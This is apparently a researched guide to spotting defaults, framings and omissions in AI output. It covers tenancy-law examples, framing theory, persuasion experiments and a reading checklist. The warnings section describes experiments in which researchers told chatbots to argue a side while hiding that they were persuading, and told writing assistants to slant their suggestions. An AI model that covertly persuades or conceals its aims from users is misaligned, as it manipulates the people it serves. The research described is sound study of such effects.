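# How to Detect Defaults, Framings and Omissions in AI-Generated Text and Images

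## What defaults, framings and omissions are and where they come from

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. The most widely used are large language models, which learn to continue a passage by training on huge collections of text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt is nearly always much shorter than the output, so the model fills in many details the user didn't specify, such as a country, a typical person or a range of opinions. The output rarely shows that other choices were available.

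The answer to "What is a tenant's notice period?" depends on the country and on whether a tenant or a landlord is asking. Since 1 May 2026, a tenant in England can leave at any time on two months' notice, according to Watford Borough Council's leaflet for tenants, *Private renting is entering a new chapter*. In Germany, a tenant generally gives three months' notice, which has to reach the landlord by the third working day of a month for that month to count, according to *Termination of leases*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. An English landlord cannot end a tenancy without a legally defined reason, and a German landlord must give three, six or nine months' notice, depending on how long the tenancy has lasted.

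"Notice period" could mean the period that applies by law when the contract is silent, or the period the two parties have agreed. According to the UK government's guide for landlords, *If your tenant wants to leave*, two months is both the fallback and the maximum in England, and the parties can agree in writing on less. An answer that opens with "two months" and one that opens with "check your agreement" may contain the same sentences, but someone who reads only the first line gets different advice. Even an answer that set out the law of every country would have to put one country first.

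### The three terms

A default is what a model produces when the request leaves a choice open. If a model answers the tenancy question with a paragraph on American leases, American law is its default. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people's questions, marks down answers that cite US regulators or dollar amounts when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless the answer prominently flags the assumption. Images have defaults too. The prompt "a living room" names no country, so the model has to choose the furniture, the windows and the weather outside.

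Framing is the selection, wording and ordering that make some aspects of a subject more prominent than others. If a tenant must give two months' notice, one answer might say that they can leave whenever they like with notice, and another that leaving means paying two more months of rent. Both are true, but the first emphasizes the tenant's freedom and the second the expense. An image generator asked to illustrate an eviction might draw a family on the pavement beside their boxes, which emphasizes the family's hardship, or a landlord at a table of unpaid bills, which emphasizes the landlord's.

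An omission is a relevant fact, alternative or viewpoint that the output leaves out. For example, according to the government guide, one joint tenant in England can end the whole tenancy without the others' agreement. If someone who shares a flat is told only "two months", the answer leaves out the fact most likely to make them lose their home. A picture of a Nairobi street with market stalls and no office towers may also contain an omission, though that is harder to establish because no picture can show everything. Texts leave out nearly everything too, so to call a gap an omission, one has to argue that the missing thing bears on what the reader wanted to know.

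Psychologists use "omission bias" to mean something different, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting, as when a parent refuses a vaccine that is safer than the disease.

### Requests that leave things open

Defaults show up most clearly in replies to an underspecified prompt, a request that several materially different outputs would satisfy. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example "Recommend me a good book", which leaves out the reader's age, interests and language. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a request that has a clear meaning but lacks a fact needed for the answer, and calls a request with more than one meaning ambiguous. The wider sense covers both and is more useful for finding defaults, but the narrower distinction explains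 why defaults are easy to miss. Unlike the competing meanings of an ambiguous request, a missing fact doesn't show in the wording, and the model can fill the gap with an assumed value and answer confidently.

Models often answer an incomplete question without pointing out the gap. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the subject of each, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026 they put both versions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the stripped questions. Of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. Models may do this more often in ordinary use, because the study's instructions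 to answer "accurately and concisely" didn't encourage explanation.

Deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report, seem to have the same habit. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined agents including Tongyi-DR, DR Tulu-8B and GPT-5.4 with tools. Most often the agents showed no awareness that the query lacked key information. When they did show awareness, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Readers can at least see a stated assumption, but in three of four conditions, runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than runs with no sign of awareness.

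### Framing as selection and salience

Research on framing long predates generative AI, and a common starting point is Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A text can do this through placement, repetition or familiar symbols. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, though a frame need not include all four. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which treated certain civil wars as the problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their actions as atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

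Entman also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option, just as accurately, as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

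What a frame excludes can matter as much as what it contains. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war now or sanctions now with war probably later. The press reported elites' disagreement over these options but did not include negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait among them. A chatbot's answer that presents "both sides" likewise depends on a decision about how many sides there are and what they disagree about. Entman also criticizes researchers who simply count positive and negative statements, because a few opposing facts scattered through a report do not amount to a rival frame.

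Entman places frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. The first fits AI output less neatly, because generated text comes from a long chain of people who wrote, filtered and rated text or gave the model instructions, rather than from a single communicator. But a reader can still identify the frame in the text through features such as keywords, stock phrases and the choice of sources, without deciding whether the model intends anything. As Entman cautions, finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody.

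*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of 227 papers on how viewpoints appear in language, argues that even texts meant only to report facts project some perspective. The choice of verb can do this. For example, "the landlord revealed that the roof leaked" treats the leak as established, while "the landlord said that the roof leaked" does not.

### The case that goes unnamed

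Linguists use the term markedness for a pattern that makes defaults hard to see. In many pairs of words, the ordinary or "unmarked" one is also the general term. For example, "lion" can mean an animal of either sex, but "lioness" means only a female. Similarly, people ask how old a child is, and "how young" would sound odd unless youth were already the topic. Social scientists extended the idea to groups of people. A society leaves the group it treats as normal unlabeled and labels the others, as in "male nurse". In the same way, AI-generated text with an American default may use "the law" for American law but "Kenyan law" for Kenya's.

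Markedness also affects word choice. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had models write self-descriptions as people from different demographic groups and identified the words that distinguished each group. Descriptions of non-White people often used words like "heritage" and "culture", and those of Black people often used "resilience" and "strength". Such words were less common when the prompt signalled the group through a name or took the form of an interview.

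For images, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, turned markedness into a number. They compared what a system makes of "a living room" with what it makes of the same prompt plus a country. Software converts each resulting text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, e, and the score is

1 − cos(e(no country), e(country)),

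which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A country with a low score is close to what the system produces when nobody names a country; in the three commercial systems they tested, that was the United States. Urman and colleagues call the score descriptive, and rightly, since a picture of a living room in Italy ought to differ from one in Japan.

### Accuracy and two senses of bias

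A factually correct answer can still contain defaults, framings and omissions. "Two months" is correct for a tenant in England, but it can assume a default country, present the rule from the tenant's side and leave out joint tenancies. Kirsten and colleagues asked current frontier models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The answers were all correct, but they all used Euclid's proof, and mathematicians know of roughly 200 others.

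Defaults can lead to errors. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the share of wrong answers among those attempted rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when the subject was removed from the question. Hedges such as "I think" were little help in spotting these errors. They appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to questions without a subject and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

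"Bias" is more ambiguous than "error" because people use it for both a measurable tendency and an injustice. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it neutrally as "deviation from a standard", and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. They report that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Suppose an image generator draws 100 aerospace engineers and eight are women. The set matches the workforce at that time but falls far short of women's share of the population. Counting the images cannot settle whether the set is unfair. Danks and London also describe cases in which a developer might deliberately train on data that depart from current statistics so that the system meets a moral standard.

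People who call something biased often don't state the standard they are judging it against. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) says that "bias" always implies "relative to" something, and cites a review in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) likewise holds that bias has meaning only against a goal or reference. *Justice After Identity* (2026) goes further, arguing that every allegation of bias ultimately invokes some conception of justice. That seems right for accusations but too strong for measurements, since a statistician can call an estimate biased without thinking that anyone has been wronged.

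Murray-Rust and colleagues would drop the word for most uses of language models, because ordinary conversation supplies no standard to deviate from, and ask instead what position the output comes from. Their objection is stronger for a poem or an essay than for the tenancy question or the hundred engineers, where one can name a standard (equal shares, a population's make-up, expert opinion) and count outputs against it. The sensible order is to report the tendency first, then the standard, and to call the result unfair only after arguing for that standard.

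### Where the choices enter

Whatever is common in a language model's training data becomes probable in its output. People choose what goes into that data, and their choices can have effects nobody intended. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe C4, a large collection of web text that its makers filtered to remove harmful content. The filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. Whether a collection counts as skewed depends on what it is supposed to represent. In an example from Danks and London, training data for a self-driving car collected only in Pittsburgh may be representative of Pittsburgh but not of the United States.

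Developers next train the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The raters' tastes and the instructions they work under therefore influence the model's answers. Developers also publish documents about the behaviour they want, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but models commonly fail to follow them, as Murray-Rust and colleagues note, so these documents are weak evidence of what a model does.

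When a company puts the finished model into a product, it adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request and that the user usually cannot see. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developer writes one layer of these instructions and the company that builds an app on the model adds another, often without seeing the first. If the app's layer asks for healthy recipes and the user types "What should I cook?", the user gets health-conscious suggestions without being told why. Asking the chatbot for its instructions may not reveal them, because some system prompts tell the model to keep them confidential. When the researchers moved the same demographic detail from the user's message to the system prompt across six commercial models of that period, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, both the descriptions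 of people and the rankings in allocation tasks changed.

In image systems, a language model often rewrites the user's prompt, expanding or translating it, before passing it to the image generator. Urman and colleagues report that users typically cannot switch this off and that the web versions do not show the rewritten prompt, though developers can read it through the programming interface.

Many chatbots also search the web and add the retrieved pages to the prompt. The answer then reflects the country, age and emphasis of those pages. For the tenancy question, a search could return a page on English law from before May 2026, and the answer could then be out of date for most tenants but correct for a few. *Tenant ends an assured or assured shorthold tenancy*, from the housing charity Shelter, explains that a private tenant who received a valid eviction notice before May 2026 stays under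 the older rules for the time being and has to give at least four weeks' notice.

The last influence is the user's wording. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the language of a question affects which country's institutions the answer assumes. Details that look irrelevant can matter too. When Sadi and colleagues put an identity in front of medical questions, such as "As a physician, I need to know:", answers were about 45% longer than those for an anonymous user. Identifying the user as a patient had much the same effect as identifying them as a physician.

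The output does not show which of these stages produced a given choice. An American default might come from the training data, from an app built for American customers or from the first three search results. The same model can also behave differently in a chat app than through the programming interface, where the system prompt is different. Anyone who records a default should therefore note the product and the date as well as the model.

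### One output is one draw

Even with every stage held fixed, the same prompt can give different outputs. A language model does not store an answer. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the system picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

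P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The answer a user sees is one draw from that distribution. Most image generators start from random noise, so each image is also one of many possible outputs. A developer can set the randomness, or "temperature", to zero so that a text model always picks the most likely token, but the result still depends on the exact wording of the prompt.

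A single answer is weak evidence of what a model typically says. Suppose one model assumes American law in 60% of its answers to the tenancy question and another in 95%. Either could easily give one American answer, but five in a row would happen about 8% of the time with the first model and 77% with the second, so repeated sampling begins to distinguish them. When Kirsten and colleagues sampled answers to "Write about a famous physicist" 100 times, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, most often Einstein, a pattern that a single essay could not have revealed. With many answers, one can also measure their spread, for instance with Hill–Shannon diversity, an effective count of the different answers.

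When a model gives the same answer every time it is sampled, the request may have been clear, or the model may have a strong default. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models short programming tasks with necessary details missing and sampled ten programs for each task. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and test set, all ten programs behaved identically.

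Different checks therefore suit different problems:

| Check | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Reading one answer closely | Unstated assumptions about country, reader or definitions; loaded wording; what comes first |
| Comparing an AI summary with its source | Facts and qualifications that the summary dropped; shifts in emphasis |
| Using a reference list (facts or viewpoints that someone compiled independently of the answer) | Omissions, and coverage, the share of the list that appears in the output |
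| Repeated sampling (the same prompt many times in fresh sessions) | The default, and how often the model departs from it |
| Paired prompts (two requests identical except for one detail) | Whether that detail, such as a name or a language, changes the output |
| Counting features in many images from a neutral prompt (one that leaves an attribute such as gender unstated) | Default people, places and settings |
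| Putting matched questions from opposing political sides | Uneven treatment of the two sides |

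## How unnoticed framing affects people who rely on AI output

To test whether slants in AI output change minds, researchers randomly assign people to see either AI output or an alternative, then compare the groups' opinions. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to favour one side. Far fewer test the model's default output, which is what most people receive.

### A default summary of two historical events

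Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested both in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's account. Another read a summary by GPT-4o (since replaced by OpenAI), which the researchers had asked to write as a "historian and teacher". Two more groups read summaries that the researchers had steered by giving GPT-4o a set of liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

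After each account, participants gave their views on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Mean opinion | Cohen's d against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

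Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary spread among individuals:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation.

A gap of 0.10 points and a d of 0.14 imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the differences between individuals were much larger than the effect of the summaries. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average gap would also be 0.10 points if one reader in ten moved a full point and the rest did not change.

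The default result is fragile, because the default summary had no statistically significant effect when Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Estimates from smaller groups are noisier and could miss an effect of this size, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

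Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's default summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, but it doesn't show which account was fairer. Shu and colleagues also found the liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests, and with simpler instructions, so it doesn't seem limited to two events or one prompt. However, they tested readers' reactions only to summaries of the original two events.

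### Summaries above search results

GPT-4o and Wikipedia may have drawn on different facts, but Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) held the facts constant in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic saw the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that emphasized only the benefits or only the harms, as GPT-4o had been instructed to do. GPT-4o wrote it from the results' headlines and snippets, so it contained nothing that wasn't already on the page.

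Compared with no summary, the benefit-framed summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale (d = 0.25), and the harm-framed summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable (d = 0.27). The two groups ended up more than three-quarters of a point apart, even though they saw identical search results. The harm-framed summaries also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, but the benefit-framed summaries' effects on those two measures were small and could have been due to chance.

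A harm-framed summary shifted attitudes by a quarter of a point more at the top of the page than halfway down, though placement made no clear difference to intentions or policy views. Benefit-framed summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, who are presumably also the most likely to look it up.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, participants couldn't click on the results, the source names were invented, and the questions came straight after the page. With working links people could look further, but a summary seems to make them less likely to. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave people a medical question and a working search page. Of those who saw an AI overview, 64% went on to view search results, compared with 85% of those who saw no overview. A larger limit is that Xu and colleagues had the summaries slanted deliberately, so their experiment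 measures how a one-sided summary affects readers but not how often search engines produce one.

### Suggestions that appear while someone writes

Autocomplete puts the slant into the user's own sentences. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest got suggested continuations from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had set to praise or criticize social media. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue its side. Surveyed afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

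Some people accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the fastest writers' posts showed the largest effect. But the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still leaned towards the assistant's side (d = 0.34).

Several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, in which they found larger shifts and tested some explanations (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). GPT-3.5 offered one group phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, that group's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer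 to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote unaided.

A third group read the assistant's arguments as a static list before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because people who chose to decline every suggestion may have differed from the unaided writers to begin with.

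In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased assistant, this time using GPT-4, shifted in the direction of the assistant's bias, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided didn't change.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments cannot identify the mechanism. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find one side's points easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already narrowed the range of ideas they considered. If that is typical, a writer can sincerely agree with every sentence and still end up with a lopsided essay. The study didn't test cause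 and effect, and its assistant was designed to be opinionated.

### Who notices

Few people in these experiments recognized the slant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people given Williams-Ceci and colleagues' assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced them.

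Whether people notice a framing depends partly on whether they agree with it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. (The researchers asked about prior views only after the writing task, so this split is approximate.) An answer that seems obviously sensible therefore deserves more suspicion than it usually gets.

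Noticing a framing may not help much either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants who recognized the bias were no less influenced by it. Those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Both findings are correlations, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice a bias or to know about AI.

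Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that experts can see when a suggestion is wrong, but that noticing a change in their own idea of the problem is a different skill. He cites an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as the students, but the agents, unlike the students, mostly denied it. The experiment did not involve AI, and Requarth concedes that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field.

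AI text with a measured tone can still change readers' beliefs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and confidence of AI answers shown to 304 people. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also shifted people's degree of belief but less often made them switch sides.

### Why some warnings fail and others work

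Warning participants about the bias did not reduce the shift in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, whether the warning came before they wrote or immediately afterwards.

Yet showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on them in a July 2026 experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policy issues. They instructed the chatbot to argue for a given policy with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to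 conceal its aim.

The plain label probably failed because 98–99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, likewise found that telling Spanish speakers that some statements were AI-generated didn't change how much they agreed with gender-biased ones.

Two further chatbot experiments help narrow down what made the difference. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of 3,208 Americans a general warning before a political conversation with a chatbot. The warning explained that people can prompt models to persuade, and that models "may present information in a biased or selective way". In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison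 (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. Some participants first read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, and others read that the model leaned towards the party they opposed.

| Experiment | What people learned | Task | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant is biased | Writing with autocomplete | None found |
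| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | Conversation | None found |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim and instructions | Conversation | About half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models can have instructions to persuade | Conversation | 46% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems may be biased | Conversation | None found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The model leans towards the other party | Conversation | 23–28% |

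The successful notices all gave people a reason to treat the model as an opponent, either a motive or a partisan loyalty. People who learned of a motive or an opposing loyalty also argued back more. The notices that failed in conversation described the model as a machine, or an imperfect machine. People don't need to know the direction of the slant for a warning to work, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as a specific one. Being able to argue back isn't enough, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's vague warning failed in a conversation.

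The autocomplete warning is harder to classify. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes it as a warning about misinformation, and Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would make it one of the vague warnings. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had said outright that the AI would be biased. If so, the difference may lie in the task, because an opponent's argument is easier to resist than a phrase already in one's own sentence. No study in this group disclosed persuasive intent to people using autocomplete, an experiment that would settle the question.

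A model can have defaults without anyone instructing it to persuade, so there may be no persuasive intent to disclose. A warning could instead state which way the model tends to lean on a subject, but someone would have to measure that first. Such warnings can also discourage people from correcting their misconceptions. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot defended the consensus among economists, and the strongest warning reduced the share of people who abandoned their misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%.

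### Small, planted and short-lived?

Most of these effects are small, so someone could accept all the results and still doubt that checking is worthwhile. A d between 0.14 and 0.28 won't turn a supporter of fluoridation into an opponent, and even the half-point shift with autocomplete is only halfway from "not sure" to the next answer.

The objection that researchers planted the biases is more serious. It applies to both autocomplete studies, the search summaries and the partisan chatbots, so the main direct evidence that an ordinary slant changes readers' opinions is Shu and colleagues' default summary. The evidence that ordinary slants exist is stronger. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts while preserving the writer's meaning, and the edits still leaned in consistent directions.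 Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that people seemed more opinionated to readers when they wrote political paragraphs with AI help than when they wrote alone. The writers objected to many of the distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning of them.

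Whether the effects last is largely unknown. Shu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues questioned participants right after they finished reading, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test whether the shift persists or builds up with repeated use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments in which the effects of persuasive conversations sometimes lasted for weeks, but a conversation designed to persuade is a much stronger influence than a summary.

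These effects may still matter because so many people receive the same default. Röttger and colleagues put the number of people who use AI for writing assistance in the hundreds of millions. Unrelated errors tend to cancel out across a large group, but a shared slant moves the group's average by its full amount, whatever the group's size. The slant matters more if AI also narrows the range of answers people see. Naaman told Science News that changing an election takes "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is true of some elections, but none of these experiments measured votes, and a shift of a fraction of a point on an attitude scale may never change how someone votes.

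Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how small nudges could add up on a social network. Each opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, person i's opinion becomes a mixture of their original view and what they see others express, after an AI has edited it:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

Here λ is the person's stubbornness, W is the influence others have on them, and f is the effect of the edit. In the simplest version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, which pulls every post slightly towards the AI's neutral point, ν.

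Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with ν = 0.8 and m = 0.9. One edit then moves a post by 0.03. If people are easily influenced (λ = 0.2), opinions settle about 0.086 above where they began, nearly three times the shift from one edit. If people give their original view half the weight (λ = 0.5), opinions shift by about 0.027, slightly less than a single edit. The amplification therefore depends on how readily people follow one another. The calculation also assumes that the same AI edits every post. It shows that a small effect on individuals could become a large one for a group, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

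### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, and for most outputs the evidence above gives no reason to try. A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds what it costs:

p × q × L × N > c,

where p is the chance that the output contains a default, framing or omission that would change what someone does, q the chance that the check finds it, L the average loss each time someone relies on the flawed output, N the number of times people will rely on it, and c the cost of the check. The stakes determine L, and reuse determines N. How contested the subject is affects p, because a contested subject gives a model more ways to be accurate and one-sided at once.

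A housing charity might want to use a chatbot's paragraph on notice periods in a leaflet. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the paragraph omits the rule that one joint tenant can end the whole tenancy, and that a check would catch the omission half the time. If the omission would cost one reader in a hundred £500, the average loss from it is £5 per reader, and the check saves an average of 12.5p per reader. That is too little to justify ten minutes' work for one reader, but it adds up to £250 for a leaflet with 2,000 readers. For a reader who knows that they share a tenancy, the possible loss is the full £500, so the check is worth £12.50 to them alone.

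People will rarely know these numbers, but rough guesses are enough to sort most cases:

- If the stakes are low, the subject is uncontested and nobody will reuse the output, skip the check.
- If the subject is contested or others will rely on the output, read it closely for assumptions and look for what it leaves out.
- If others will reuse output on a contested subject, as with a school handout or a template for customer replies, repeat the prompt and compare the results with an independent list of facts or viewpoints.
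- If a mistake could cost someone their health, home or savings, check even an uncontested answer that only one person will use.

Looking at search results as well as the AI's answer may help. Bink and colleagues planted a wrong answer in their AI overviews. In an exploratory analysis, people who viewed search results answered the medical question correctly 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely both to view the results and to answer correctly, so we can't attribute the whole gap to viewing them. An even easier precaution is to write down one's own thoughts before asking the AI, as Naaman does, to have something to compare the answer with.

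## Reading a single answer for its assumptions and framing

The simplest check is to read the answer carefully, which requires no special tools. In *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, Voitl and Roth (2026) take a guide that the American media watchdog Project Censored wrote for journalism and apply it to AI summaries. Readers using the guide examine a story's sources, word choice and missing context. Voitl and Roth compare an AI summary to a camera viewfinder, except that the user mostly can't tell where the frame ends. They add that the question may be framed too, because people sometimes "take a contested premise as a given". The reading should therefore begin with the prompt.

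Voitl and Roth cite no trial of frame-checking. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognized a chatbot's slant were no less influenced by it than those who didn't. The pencil marks are useful mainly as a list of things to look up or ask about.

### Eight questions

1. What question does the answer respond to? Write it in the margin and compare it with the question asked. An answer can slide from "Is this legal?" to "Is this wise?" without a break.
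2. Which place, period and kind of user does it assume? Circle currencies, laws, agencies, units, words like "currently", and advice that only some people could follow.
3. Which definition does it use? "Unemployed" can mean everyone without a job who is looking for one, or only those who claim a benefit.
4. Who causes things, and who drops out? Underline the subject of each verb. A passive ("the workers were dismissed") and an abstract noun ("the dismissals") can both hide the employer.
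5. Which claims carry a hedge, such as "may", "some" or "critics say", and which are flat statements? Look for hedges that all fall on one side.
6. What comes first, and what comes last?
7. What does the answer compare each number with? Forty murders might be a record low for a city and still twice the national rate.
8. Whose sources does it cite, and for which claims?

Individual words and phrases are also worth marking. Daffara and colleagues list several signals of ideological bias, including one-sided terms ("pro-life"), fixed phrases associated with one side ("illegal aliens"), intensifiers ("fantastic"), metaphors, and words that imply a judgement, such as "murdered" instead of "killed".

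None of these marks proves a fault. Writers use the passive when nobody knows who acted, and they may hedge a claim because the evidence for it is weaker.

The links in an answer may be less varied than they look. In *WildSEEK*, GPT-5.4 with web search used 1,338 different websites for questions that called for analysis, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 10,033 for the same questions. Narrow sourcing can still be credible, though, since 76% of GPT-5.4's rated sources counted as highly credible, compared with 72% of Claude's.

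### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Why has my rent gone up so much?" The left-hand column shows an invented answer, including invented figures, with one sentence per row.

| Answer | What to mark |
|---|---|
| Rents have climbed in recent years because demand for housing has outpaced supply. | The user asked about one rent, and this explains rents in general. The cause is a market with no people in it. |
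| Rents on new leases rose 6% last year, down from 9% the year before, according to a landlords' association. | "Rent" now means rent on new leases, which may differ from what existing tenants pay. Next to 9%, 6% looks like relief. "Last year" has no date. The figure comes from one side. |
| Owners have also had to absorb higher property taxes and insurance premiums. | Landlords appear for the first time, as people who bear costs. To "absorb" a cost is to not pass it on, which would be an odd reason for a rent increase. |
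| Over the same year, wages grew 4%. | Rents outpaced wages, but the reader has to work that out. |
| In some buildings, rents were raised by more than costs, which tenants' groups claim is profiteering. | The passive removes the landlords. Tenants' groups "claim", while the landlords' association got "according to". |
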